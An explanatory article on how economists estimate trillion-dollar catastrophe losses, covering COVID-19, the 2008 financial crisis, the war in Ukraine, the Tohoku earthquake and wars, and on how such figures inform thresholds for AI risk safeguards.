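# Trillion-dollar catastrophes: how their losses are estimated and used to judge risks from AI

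## What a trillion-dollar loss is and which events have caused one

A trillion-dollar catastrophe is an event whose losses, expressed in money, total at least one trillion US dollars. Economists have estimated losses of this size for the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2008 financial crisis and several wars. No earthquake, hurricane or cyberattack has yet caused losses this large.

People estimate losses this large to decide which possible disasters justify spending money on precautions. During the pandemic, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated what Covid-19 would cost the United States and used the figure to argue for mass testing. According to Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion*, they calculated that spending $6 million to test 100,000 people and trace the contacts of the infected would avert $176 million in costs, a return of about thirty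 to one. The same programme might not have been worth running against a much milder disease.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). He asks which abilities would make a future AI model dangerous enough to justify expensive safeguards or a delayed release. In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits lost by delaying the AI. For scale, he cites past events that cost tens of billions or even trillions of dollars. He also warns that we can't simply infer the likelihood or size of a future AI disaster from statistics on past disasters. Past disasters do at least give a sense of how severe an event must be to cost a trillion dollars.

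### How large a trillion dollars is

Sums of this size are usually compared with gross domestic product (GDP). *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, defines U.S. GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labor and property in the United States.

US gross domestic product (GDP) was $32.5 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. (An annual rate is the quarter's output scaled up to a full year.) The *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects a world GDP of $126.3 trillion for 2026. One trillion dollars is therefore about 3 percent of a year's US output, or eleven days of it, and 0.8 percent of the world's, or a little under three days.

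A large economy can lose $1 trillion gradually. If US output runs just 1 percent below the level it would otherwise have reached, the shortfall passes $1 trillion in a little over three years. Economists call the path the economy would otherwise have taken the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so any figure for the loss depends on an estimate of it.

### Destroyed property and lost output

The UN's disaster agency splits economic loss into two parts. In UNDRR's *Economic loss*, direct economic loss is the money value of the physical assets that a disaster wholly or partly destroys, such as homes, hospitals, power lines and industrial plants. Indirect economic loss is the decline in value added that follows. (A firm's value added is what it sells its product for, minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. GDP is roughly the sum of everyone's.)

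Direct damage is the cost of repairing or replacing the physical property an event damages or destroys. Output loss is the goods and services an economy fails to produce because of the event, summed over time. Total loss is both of these plus the money value economists put on deaths and illness, with nothing counted twice.

That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because direct damage is a stock and output loss is a flow. Suppose a fire destroys a factory that would cost $100 million to rebuild and that produced $20 million of value added a year. The building and its machines are a stock, which has a value on any given day, while the value added is a flow, which can be measured only over a period of time. If rebuilding takes two years, the direct damage is $100 million and the output loss is $40 million, for a total of $140 million.

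Now suppose nobody rebuilds. The loss can still be estimated as the replacement cost plus the output lost until a replacement could be running. Adding the $100 million to $20 million for every year the factory would have run would count much of the same loss twice, because a buyer would have paid for the factory only for what it was going to produce.

The $40 million is also a loss to one factory, and the loss to the economy may be smaller. The country loses less output, perhaps almost none, if a competitor with idle machines makes the goods instead, but it loses the full $40 million if every competitor has shut down too.

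The UN's fuller description of indirect loss, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Indirect economic) loss*, covers business interruption, broken supply chains, temporary unemployment, rising prices, growing government debt, falling stock prices and a decline in GDP. These losses can occur far from the disaster area, often after a delay. The list helps identify effects, but adding them together can count the same loss twice. A fall in a company's share price largely reflects investors' estimate of the profits it will lose, so it should not be added to a total that already includes the lost output. Government borrowing mostly shifts the cost from this year's taxpayers to later ones.

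GDP by itself is a poor measure of direct damage. National statisticians calculate it "without making deductions for depreciation of fabricated assets" or for the depletion of natural resources, according to the World Bank's definition in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*. When an earthquake flattens a city, the destruction of buildings does not itself reduce GDP. GDP falls because shops and factories stop working, and it may then rise during rebuilding, even though the city is only replacing what it lost.

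International disaster monitoring has the opposite gap. The UN Statistics Division's *Economic Loss*, which argues for concepts that apply across countries and kinds of disaster, explains that direct economic loss is a core indicator for both the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. A pandemic or a banking crisis can cost trillions but destroys hardly any buildings, so it would score close to zero on this indicator.

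Even when a disaster causes physical damage, its indirect losses can exceed its direct ones. Country-level evidence in PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect losses* indicates that this happens particularly where the economy recovers poorly from shocks. Disaster databases also rarely include psychological, cultural or environmental harm, because it has no market price. Published totals therefore omit some of the harm, and it is hard to know how much.

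### Dollars of different years, and other currencies

A fixed threshold of $1 trillion gets easier to reach as prices rise. FRED's tables put US GDP for 2025 at $30.8 trillion in 2025 prices and $23.9 trillion in 2017 prices. The second figure is real GDP, which FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* defines as the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services produced in the US. Both figures cover the same goods and services, so their ratio shows that prices rose about 29 percent over the eight years. A loss of $1 trillion in 2017 therefore corresponds to about $1.29 trillion in 2025.

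Adjusting for inflation greatly changes the dollar figure for the Second World War, but it still doesn't make the comparison with recent events fair, because economies have also grown in real terms. A war that consumed half of a country's income in the 1940s can look modest in today's dollars beside a recession in a much larger modern economy. Dividing each loss by the GDP of its own year accounts for this growth. Neither method is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used for a given figure.

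Exchange rates also affect the size of a loss in dollars. The World Bank converts most countries' GDP into dollars at the official exchange rate of a single year, and analysts often convert losses the same way. Ten trillion yen of damage is then $125 billion when a dollar costs 80 yen and $67 billion when it costs 150, even though the physical damage is the same.

The alternative to market exchange rates is purchasing power parity, a set of conversion rates at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. Rents and haircuts are cheap in poor countries, so those countries' output and losses look larger at these rates than at market ones. The IMF projects world output for 2026 at $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity and $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. A trillion dollars is therefore under half a percent of the world economy by the first measure and 0.8 percent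 by the second.

### Why slow costs are a separate matter

Cutler and Summers remarked that their pandemic total of $16 trillion was about as large as the estimated damage from 50 years of climate change. The comparison is fair for total size, but $16 trillion over 50 years averages about $320 billion a year, whereas they expected most of the pandemic's cost to fall within two years.

Any steady annual cost eventually adds up to a trillion dollars. At $50 billion a year it takes twenty years, and at $10 billion it takes a century, so whether the total reaches a trillion depends on the period chosen. Annual estimates of "the cost of cybercrime" have a related problem, because they add up a huge number of separate thefts and extortions by mostly unrelated culprits. Such an estimate may be a good measure of how much crime there is, but it gives very little information about how much damage one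 attack could do.

Sudden and steady losses also call for different decisions. A pandemic may or may not come next year, so a planner has to weigh its cost by its probability. Cybercrime next year is almost certain, so the planner needs to know how much of it a given measure would prevent. Steady losses also give people time to respond. In Karnofsky's example of an AI model that is very good at fraud, early incidents might push banks to improve their fraud detection, partly by using the same AI, before the damage gets too large. A sudden event leaves much less opportunity to learn from early incidents.

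The distinction between a single event and ongoing losses is sometimes unclear. A hurricane is a sudden event, but an estimate of climate damage may also include its losses, in which case adding the two counts them twice. A war can last twenty years. A workable rule is to treat losses as one event when they trace back to one identifiable trigger. Wars fit this rule, though imperfectly.

### The events compared

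The table is not a ranking, because its figures count different things. It gives two estimates for the pandemic, one for the United States by Cutler and Summers and one for the world, about $13.8 trillion, by Agarwal (2025) in *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays*. Cutler and Summers gave the costs of the 2008 recession and the wars after 11 September 2001 only as ratios to their pandemic figures, so the dollar amounts for those events are calculated from the ratios. The entries for the Second World War, the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Hurricane Katrina (which flooded New Orleans) and NotPetya (malware that disabled company computers across the world) are only rough orders of magnitude.

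| Event | Figure | What it counts | Area | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Several trillion in today's dollars | Military spending only; destroyed cities and deaths come on top | United States | 1941–1945 | Order of magnitude |
| Wars after 11 September 2001 | Somewhat below $8.1 trillion | Money spent | United States | 2001 to the pandemic | Ratio in Harvard Magazine |
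| 2008 financial crisis | About $1.9 trillion | Output loss | United States | Recession that began in 2007–2008 | Ratio in Harvard Magazine |
| COVID-19 | $16.2 trillion | Output loss, deaths, long-term illness, mental health | United States | To autumn 2021, as forecast during the pandemic | Harvard Magazine |
| COVID-19 | About $13.8 trillion | Economic losses | World | 2020–2024 | Agarwal |
| Tohoku earthquake and tsunami | Low hundreds of billions | Mainly direct damage | Japan | 2011 | Order of magnitude |
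| Hurricane Katrina | Above $100 billion | Mainly direct damage | US Gulf Coast | 2005 | Order of magnitude |
| NotPetya | Around $10 billion | Repairs and interrupted business | World | 2017 | Order of magnitude |

The two rows for COVID-19 show how much the third column matters, since the loss for the United States is larger than the loss for the whole world. This is partly because only $7.6 trillion of the American figure is lost output. The other $8.6 trillion covers deaths, lasting illness and mental-health costs, which estimates of economic losses normally leave out.

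The table has only eight events, picked by hand, so any pattern is tentative. Physical destruction in one place seems to cause losses well below a trillion dollars. The Tohoku earthquake was among the most powerful on record and struck a rich, densely built country, but a trillion dollars is still several times the damage it caused. An earthquake can destroy only what is within its reach. The Second World War caused more damage because armies kept destroying cities for years, in dozens of countries.

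Lost output has no such limit. The 2008 crisis left the buildings standing and still cost the United States nearly $2 trillion in goods and services that nobody produced. A shortfall of a percent or two across an entire economy outweighs the total ruin of a town, and it grows for as long as it lasts. The wars after 2001 also owe their size to duration. Spread over the nearly two decades that the figure covers, the American outlay averages less than half a trillion dollars a year. (It is also a different sort of cost from the others, since it measures what a government chose to spend and leaves out what the fighting destroyed abroad.)

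Deaths alone can also cause a trillion-dollar loss. Cutler and Summers valued each life at $7 million, which they regarded as fairly conservative, so about 143,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion. They expected 625,000 deaths from COVID-19 in the United States, a loss of $4.4 trillion, not including economic losses such as those from closed restaurants.

An event can affect many countries without causing a trillion-dollar loss. NotPetya hit firms in many countries, but most of the world's businesses kept running, and the victims restored their systems before the lost output grew very large.

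War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The closure, still in effect in October 2026, is a borderline case. The IMF estimates that it would have taken 0.9 percentage points off world growth this year if nobody had found other supplies, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). That is a little over $1 trillion at market exchange rates and close to $2 trillion at purchasing power parity. Rerouted Gulf oil, extra production elsewhere, stored oil and an economy that needs less oil than it once did cut the loss to about 0.3 points, or under $400 billion at market rates.

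The Gulf has fared far worse. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports forecasts that the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar will each shrink by about a sixth in 2026. That would be catastrophic for each country, but their economies are too small to change the world total much. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, says the countermeasures are becoming less effective as the war continues. The IMF's forecast assumes that the strait reopens in March 2027 and that conditions are broadly back to normal by that October, and each further month of delay would increase the losses.

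## Counting destroyed property, interrupted business and the cost of war

Governments and aid agencies often estimate the cost of a disaster with a damage-and-loss assessment, a method that the World Bank, the European Union and the United Nations developed together. Assessors work out what the event destroyed in each sector of the economy, from housing to banking, which activities it interrupted and how much recovery will cost. The same institutions have adapted the method to the war in Ukraine. The fifth assessment by the World Bank (2026) and its partners, including the Ukrainian government, covers the 46 months from the Russian invasion of February 2022 to the end of 2025.

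### A damage-and-loss assessment, step by step

Assessors first count what stood in each region before the event, such as flats, kilometres of road and power stations. They then estimate what share of each the event damaged or destroyed. In Ukraine they use satellite images and records of where attacks took place. They found that about 14 percent of the country's housing had been damaged or destroyed, affecting more than 3 million households.

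Assessors then put a price on the damage. Suppose shelling destroys 100 flats in a town and damages another 200. If each flat would cost $50,000 to replace and each repair costs 30 percent of that, the direct damage is 100 × $50,000 plus 200 × $15,000, or $8 million. For Ukraine, assessors use replacement prices from before February 2022.

Assessors then estimate what the World Bank calls losses: missing revenue, disrupted services, higher running costs and the removal of debris. Of the $25 billion in housing losses, $17 billion is rent that landlords did not receive. Disrupted access to Ukraine's Black Sea ports accounts for about 60 percent of transport losses, and another 27 percent is overflight fees that foreign airlines used to pay. Because interruptions continue after the cut-off date, the World Bank adds a projection for the following 18 months.

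The last step is to estimate recovery needs, the cost of repairing and rebuilding over the next ten years. Needs can exceed the damage because assessors use current prices and assume that new buildings will be safer and better insulated than the old ones. But needs exclude most past losses, because spending now can't recover lost output, such as the steel that a mill failed to make in 2023. The needs figure is therefore a construction and recovery budget, rather than the sum of damage and losses or the cost of the war.

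The table gives the World Bank's figures for six of the 18 sectors, in billions of dollars.

| Sector | Damage | Losses | Recovery needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 61.1 | 25.0 | 89.8 |
| Transport | 40.3 | 58.9 | 96.3 |
| Energy | 24.8 | 88.2 | 90.6 |
| Commerce and industry | 19.2 | 232.9 | 63.3 |
| Agriculture | 12.1 | 78.0 | 55.3 |
| Health | 1.8 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| All 18 sectors | 195.1 | 666.7 | 587.7 |

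Commerce and industry lost twelve times as much from interruption as from destruction. Power cuts, air-raid alerts and blocked export routes stop work even at firms whose buildings are intact.

### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose a missile destroys a factory worth $10 million that would have earned its owner $1 million a year, and nobody rebuilds it. The owner has lost $10 million. The factory's price already reflects its future earnings, so adding them would count the same loss twice.

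The same loss can also appear in several people's accounts. Suppose the owner had borrowed $6 million against the factory and now defaults. The bank loses $6 million and the owner, who no longer has to repay the loan, loses only $4 million, so the total is still $10 million. An insurance payout likewise moves part of the loss from the owner to the insurer without adding to it.

In Ukraine, the assessors estimated that households had lost $89.1 billion in income but left this out of the total because it overlaps with losses in other sectors. A worker's lost wages, for example, are part of what the employer failed to produce. They also recorded an 89 percent fall in the output of irrigated crops only under agriculture, although broken irrigation systems contributed to it. Banks' expected credit losses of $5.2 billion may be partly double-counted, because about a third of them come from the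 destruction of borrowers' buildings and other collateral, which may already appear under damage. Any such double count would be less than $2 billion.

### From insurance claims to total damage

Surveying every damaged building takes time and money. In the United States, researchers can start from insurance claims, which insurers record in detail, and scale them up to include uninsured property. If insurance covers a quarter of the damage, the total is four times the claims.

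Smith and Katz (2013), in *U.S. Billion-dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, describe how a government series did this for every US weather disaster since 1980 that cost at least $1 billion. The multiplier depended on the hazard:

- For floods where about 25 percent of properties had flood insurance, the researchers multiplied claims by 4.
- For most severe storms they assumed that insurance covered 80 percent of losses and multiplied by 1.25. When insured losses in one state passed $1 billion, they assumed 70 percent and multiplied by 1.42.
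- For hurricanes they doubled the claims for wind damage and added flood claims separately.
- For crops they assumed that farmers insured 70 percent of their acres and 70 percent of the yield on them. Insurance then covers 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the crop, so they multiplied by about 2.

When insurance covers only a small share of damage, a small error in estimating that share greatly changes the estimate of total damage. With $1 billion in flood claims, total damage is $4 billion if coverage is 25 percent and $5 billion if it is 20 percent. For storms, the same five-point error, using 75 percent instead of 80, raises the total by less than a tenth. Flood coverage is also hard to estimate. Smith and Katz cite research that found flood insurance on 22 percent of homes in the high-risk zones of the Midwest, 61 percent in those of the South, and fewer than 10 percent outside such zones.

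Using one average rate can also bias the total downwards. Suppose two floods each lead to $1 billion in claims, with insurance covering 20 percent of the damage in one and 60 percent in the other. The true damage is $5 billion in the first and about $1.7 billion in the second, or about $6.7 billion in total, but applying the average rate of 40 percent to both gives only $5 billion. Smith and Katz calculated that the multipliers could understate average losses by roughly 10 to 15 percent, and the series' compilers later revised their figures to correct for this.

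The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, ran the series until 2025, when it announced that it would stop, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes", according to Fox Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, took over in July 2025 and kept both the method and the lead scientist, Adam Smith. As of September 2026, its *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists 453 events that together cost more than $3.2 trillion.

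Pielke, in *"Billion Dollar Disasters" are a National Embarrassment*, argues that the series is unreliable for judging trends in disasters or their costs because its compilers adjust for inflation but not for the growing amount of property exposed to disasters. He identified nine disasters from 1980 alone that are missing from the list but would have passed $1 billion if they had struck in 2012, when the country was more developed. That is a good reason not to treat the rising count as a measure of worsening weather, and Climate Central itself attributes part of the rise to new building in vulnerable places. The objection applies less to estimates of what a single storm cost.

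No American weather disaster so far appears to have cost anywhere near a trillion dollars. Smith and Katz put the combined cost of all 31 billion-dollar hurricanes and tropical storms between 1980 and 2011, including Katrina, at $418 billion in 2011 prices. Katrina alone cost roughly $200 billion in today's prices.

### Following a shutdown through suppliers

Climate Central counts business interruption at the damaged site but not losses elsewhere in the supply chain. Economists often estimate those losses with an input-output model, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own sales.

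Suppose an earthquake closes a car plant for a month and costs it $100 million in sales. For each dollar of sales, the car maker spends 40 cents on steel, and the steel mill spends 25 cents on electricity. The mill loses $40 million in orders and the power company loses $10 million. The three companies' lost sales add up to $150 million, but the economy has lost only $100 million of value added: $60 million at the car plant, $30 million at the mill and $10 million at the power company. Adding up sales counts the steel once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the car.

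In a real economy the power company also buys cars, so the effects go round in loops. If *d* is the list of lost sales to final customers and *A* is the table of purchases per dollar, the first round of lost orders is *Ad*, the next is *A²d*, and so on. The rounds get smaller and add up to

*x* = *d* + *Ad* + *A²d* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

where *x* is the list of each industry's lost sales and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

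This version of the model traces the effect of lost orders on suppliers, but shortages can also affect customers. If a factory that makes a $50 chip shuts down, the assembly of $30,000 cars can stop, so the loss may be hundreds of times the value of the missing part.

Both calculations treat production as a fixed recipe. The car maker must use exactly 40 cents of steel per dollar of sales, and a plant without its usual chips must stop. This is fairly realistic in the first days after a disaster, but less so as managers use up stocks, find other suppliers and redesign products. If drivers buy from a rival that has spare capacity and orders from the same steel mill, the mill and the power company lose nothing and the national loss is close to zero. The original plant may also recover some sales by running extra shifts when it reopens. A standard input-output model leaves out these adjustments,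 so it tends to overstate losses, especially for shutdowns that last months.

### Why the Tohoku earthquake cost less than a trillion dollars

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan's Tohoku region in March 2011 destroyed property and also interrupted supply chains well beyond the coast. The Japanese government estimated the direct damage at about 17 trillion yen, or a little over $200 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That figure leaves out the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government later expected clean-up and compensation for the accident to cost more than 20 trillion yen, very roughly another $200 billion.

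The lost output was much smaller. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021) followed the shock through the suppliers and customers of the firms it hit. They estimated that it took about half a percentage point off Japan's growth in the following year, or about $30 billion in an economy of around $6 trillion.

About 20,000 people died or went missing. Valuing each life at $7 million, as Cutler and Summers did for COVID-19, adds about $140 billion. The total is somewhat under $600 billion, and it probably includes some double counting, since part of the Fukushima compensation replaces lost business income.

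The total stayed below a trillion dollars mainly because the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output. Even if every business in them had closed for a year, the direct output loss would have been under $300 billion. Factories elsewhere ran short of parts, but most found replacements or were resupplied within months.

### What governments spend on wars

A war can cause destruction for years, and governments also spend heavily on fighting it. Many well-known estimates start from this spending. In their 2008 book on the Iraq war, *The Three Trillion Dollar War*, Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes count military operations, interest on government borrowing and decades of care for veterans. They add costs that the government does not pay, such as the economic value of lives lost and injuries, and the harm that higher oil prices did to the economy. The budget estimate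 from Brown University's Costs of War project covers all the American wars after 11 September 2001 and counts only government spending, including interest and veterans' care. The figure of somewhat less than $8.1 trillion given earlier for those wars also measures spending.

One objection to counting government spending as a cost is that much of the money stays within the economy. When the government pays a soldier $50,000, the soldier gains what taxpayers lose. The same is true of money that goes to the shareholders and employees of the company that makes the soldier's rifle. On this view, a budget total mostly measures transfers, and measured GDP may even rise. American output grew rapidly during the Second World War, when the government spent several trillion of today's dollars on the military.

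The war still uses up labour and goods. Soldiers could have been building houses, and the steel in a sunken ship is lost. American car makers stopped producing for civilians in 1942, and for more than three years households could hardly buy a new car at any price. GDP counted the tanks that the car makers built instead, even though households could not use them.

I think the reply succeeds for most military spending, though the objection is right about some items. Spending costs society less when it employs people who would otherwise have no job, such as some Americans in 1940. Interest paid to domestic bondholders is a transfer. Adding it to the original spending can also count part of the same cost twice, because if a government borrows $1 trillion for a war, the value today of all its future repayments is $1 trillion. Veterans' medical care is a cost to society because it takes up the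 time of doctors and nurses.

### How much poorer a war makes an economy

The cost of a war can also be estimated from changes in output. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 60 countries over 150 years and found that a war of average intensity goes with a fall in output of close to 10 percent in the country where it is fought, and a rise in consumer prices of about 20 percent.

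The estimate depends heavily on which wars are included. The first version of the paper by Federle and colleagues covered large wars between states and reported a fall of 30 percent. A September 2024 draft on wars between states put the average at 20 percent. The published paper also includes wars within countries, which probably explains part of why its estimate is lower. The 10 percent figure may therefore not apply to a major invasion.

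The same percentage loss of output also amounts to very different sums in different countries. A 10 percent fall costs Afghanistan about $2 billion a year and would cost the United States more than $3 trillion. Estimates for the Iraq and Afghanistan wars therefore consist largely of American spending. Iraq and Afghanistan suffered most of the destruction, but their economies were too small for lost output to add much to a dollar total.

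Lost output and extra military spending can be added together without counting anything twice. A country that produces $100 billion a year and spends $3 billion of it on its army has $97 billion left for everything else. If war cuts its output to $90 billion and raises army spending to $20 billion, it has $70 billion left. Civilians lose $27 billion in goods and services, $10 billion from the fall in output and $17 billion from the extra military spending. The fall in GDP leaves out the $17 billion, which is more than half of the cost. Foreign aid would shift some of the loss abroad.

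In Ukraine, different methods give very different totals. The World Bank reports that GDP fell by 28.8 percent in 2022 and was still 21 percent below its 2021 level in 2025. Over those four years, the shortfall comes to about one year's output, or roughly $200 billion. The World Bank's estimate of losses, which covers 64 months, is $667 billion. Even if output had stayed at its 2022 low for all 64 months, the shortfall would be only about $300 billion. The World Bank's figure is higher partly because it includes pollution, missed health screenings and lost schooling, which GDP mostly excludes, as well as lost revenue, some of which firms would have passed on to their suppliers. Military production has also kept GDP up.

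The estimates of lost capital are even further apart. The Kiel Institute's *Economic Fallout* (2024) projects, based on past wars, that Ukraine will lose almost $1 trillion of its capital stock by 2026, about five times the direct damage that the World Bank found. The Kiel figure probably includes factories and houses that would have been built without the war, while the World Bank counts only damage to things that existed.

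The World Bank's estimates of damage and losses add up to $862 billion. The Kiel Institute expected countries outside the fighting to lose a further $250 billion of output, which would bring the total to about $1.1 trillion. Both figures are uncertain, and the World Bank's estimate of losses may be too high. But the total leaves out Russia's costs, Ukraine's military spending and any value for the lives lost, including those of at least 15,000 civilians, so the war has very probably cost more than a trillion dollars.

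## Measuring lost output: the 2008 financial crisis

The cost of the 2008 financial crisis was mainly lost output. Losses on American mortgages in 2007 made lenders doubt one another's solvency, and households and firms then found it much harder to borrow. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) that real GDP fell by nearly 5 percent between December 2007 and June 2009.

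Estimates of the total output lost to the 2008 financial crisis range from about $1.9 trillion for the United States, in Cutler and Summers's comparison of the crisis with the pandemic, to $200 trillion for the world. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much economies would have produced without the crisis and how long the shortfall would last.

### The calculation

Economists choose a counterfactual path for output, subtract actual output from it in each year, discount each year's shortfall and add up the results:

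*L* = Σ (*C*ₜ − *Y*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, for *t* = 1, 2, … , *T*

*L* is the total loss, and *t* is the number of years since the crisis began. *C*ₜ is output in year *t* on the counterfactual path, and *Y*ₜ is actual output in that year, or a forecast of it. Both are adjusted for inflation. *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *T* is the last year counted.

Discounting turns a future loss into its present value. At 5 percent a year, $105 lost a year from now counts as $100 today, because $100 invested at that rate would grow to $105.

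Suppose an economy would have produced $20 trillion a year, but a crisis cuts its output by 5 percent, or $1 trillion, in the first year. If the gap then closes by one percentage point a year, the losses over five years are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent of that $20 trillion. Ignoring growth and discounting, they total 15 percent, or $3 trillion. With 2 percent annual growth and a 5 percent discount rate, the total falls only to about $2.75 trillion.

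Now suppose the economy returns to its old growth rate but never makes up the lost ground. The shortfall stays at 5 percent of output and grows in dollars as the economy does. In present value, each year's loss is (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*) times the loss of the year before, where *g* is the growth rate. As long as *r* is larger than *g*, the endless series adds up to

*L* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

where *D* is the first year's loss. With the same 5 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth, the total is $1 trillion divided by 0.03, or about $33 trillion. The first year is identical in both cases, but the permanent loss is eleven times the temporary one.

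The permanent total also depends heavily on the discount rate, rising to $50 trillion at 4 percent and $100 trillion at 3 percent, and it has no limit at 2 percent or below. Only about a quarter of the $33 trillion falls within the first ten years, and half comes after the twenty-fourth. It is hard to say anything useful about what an economy would have produced that many years later if the crisis had not happened.

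The simplest way to estimate lost output is to assume that output would have stayed at its pre-crisis level. US GDP regained that level in the third quarter of 2011, and the shortfall until then totals roughly $1 trillion, based on GAO data. But the economy would normally have grown over those years, so this method misses most of the loss. Most researchers instead extend a growth trend, which requires them to choose which trend to use.

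### Estimates for the 2008 crisis

In *How Bad Was It?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) estimated the American loss using three paths that output might have followed without the crisis. The highest has GDP per person growing at 2.1 percent a year, its average from 1984 to 2007. Another has output per working-age adult growing at 2 percent a year, which allows for an ageing population. The lowest is based on the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) estimate of potential output, which is what the economy can produce with normal use of its workers and machines. The CBO, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, believed that the crisis had reduced potential output, so Atkinson and colleagues added that reduction back.

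Oil prices reached a record in 2008, and such steep rises have often preceded recessions, so they ran each calculation twice. Their model predicted that the oil shock alone would have caused a small recession, with unemployment rising to 6.5 percent. The right-hand column below includes only the output lost beyond that. The figures are in trillions of 2012 dollars.

| Counterfactual path | No recession without the crisis | Small oil recession without the crisis |
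|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in GDP per person | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Steady growth in output per working-age adult | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| CBO potential output, without crisis damage | 7.7 | 6.0 |

Estimates of the lost output range from $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or 40 to 90 percent of one year's output. The choice of path that output is assumed to follow changes the estimate by about $6 trillion, and the oil shock changes it by about $2 trillion.

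The researchers had actual output only up to 2012. For later years they used a model that forces output back to its trend by around 2021, and they discounted at 3.5 percent. On the most generous path, output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year until it neared the trend, which they conceded would be an extreme surprise. Professional forecasters expected only 2 to 3 percent. Using those forecasts and stopping the count in 2023 raises the range to between $9.9 trillion and $25.2 trillion. Changing the discount rate has less effect. The original range becomes 47 to 112 percent of a year's output with no discounting, and 33 to 74 percent with a 7 percent rate.

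GAO's much-repeated figure of $13 trillion is more a scenario than an estimate of what the crisis cost. GAO reviewed other people's research and concluded that the loss could be anywhere from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. Some of the studies had found that banking crises before 2007 did lasting damage, potentially worth more than a full year's GDP. GAO calculated that if the 2008 crisis turned out as badly, the present value of the loss could exceed $13 trillion.

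Haldane (2010), in *The $100 Billion Question*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated the world's lost output from the crisis. He started from a 2009 shortfall of 6.5 percent of world output, or $4 trillion, and assumed that a quarter, a half or all of it would be permanent. He used a growth rate of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent. If the whole shortfall is permanent, the loss is $4 trillion divided by 0.02, the difference between the two rates, or $200 trillion. If only a quarter is permanent, the formula gives $50 trillion, a little below the $60 trillion at the low end of his published range. Haldane called his choice of rates somewhat arbitrary, and a discount rate of 4 percent would have raised his upper figure to $400 trillion.

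The table compares these estimates with two smaller ones that GAO cites, from the CBO and from economists at the IMF.

| Estimate | Area | When output catches up with the counterfactual | Discount rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF economists | United States | Count stops after four years | None | 31% of a year's output, about $4.5 trillion |
| CBO | United States | 2018 | None | $5.7 trillion |
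| Atkinson and colleagues | United States | Around 2021 | 3.5% | $6–14 trillion |
| Atkinson and colleagues, with professional forecasts | United States | Count stops in 2023 | 3.5% | $9.9–25.2 trillion |
| GAO, if the damage matches some earlier crises | United States | Possibly never | Varies by study | Above $13 trillion |
| Haldane | World | Never, for a quarter to all of the gap | 5% | $60–200 trillion |

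The CBO's figure is low partly because the agency compared actual output with potential output, which it believed the crisis had reduced. Cutler and Summers's $1.9 trillion estimate probably covers only the first few years, since a 5 percent gap in a $15 trillion economy adds up to that much in about two and a half years.

Haldane's figures are higher partly because they cover the whole world. The United States produced about a quarter of world output in 2009, so his range scaled to the U.S. economy is very roughly $15 trillion to $50 trillion. Most of the remaining difference arises because he assumes permanent losses. If the gap in world output had instead closed by half a percentage point a year, the loss would have been about $28 trillion, ignoring growth and discounting.

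The cost of government rescues is separate from lost output. Haldane put the expected loss to American taxpayers from bailing out banks at around $100 billion, less than 1 percent of GDP. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, put the total cost of the crisis at $12.8 trillion by including output that the country would have lost if the government had not intervened. Atkinson and colleagues rejected including this output because the intervention prevented its loss, though the avoided loss may be a good measure of what the intervention achieved.

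### Was output too high before the crisis?

If a credit boom had pushed output above a sustainable level by 2007, a trend that starts from 2007 output is too high, and so is every year's estimated loss.

National statistics may have made the boom look more productive than it was. When a bank makes more risky loans, its interest income rises, and statisticians count part of the increase as value added even if many borrowers later default. Haldane and Madouros (2011), in *What is the Contribution of the Financial Sector?*, cite research on the eurozone in which adjusting for risk-taking cut the measured output of finance by 25 to 40 percent. In Britain, the same adjustment would cut the financial sector's 2009 output by £35 billion to £55 billion, or roughly 2.5 to 4 percent of GDP. They expected total GDP to fall by less, because other firms buy many of the banks' services, and if banks produced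 less than the statistics show, some of those firms produced more.

Atkinson and colleagues reply that American spending grew unusually fast in the 2000s but GDP did not, with imports making up the difference. A family that borrowed against its house to buy a Korean television added to American spending but hardly at all to American output. The CBO also judged that output was close to its potential when the recession began.

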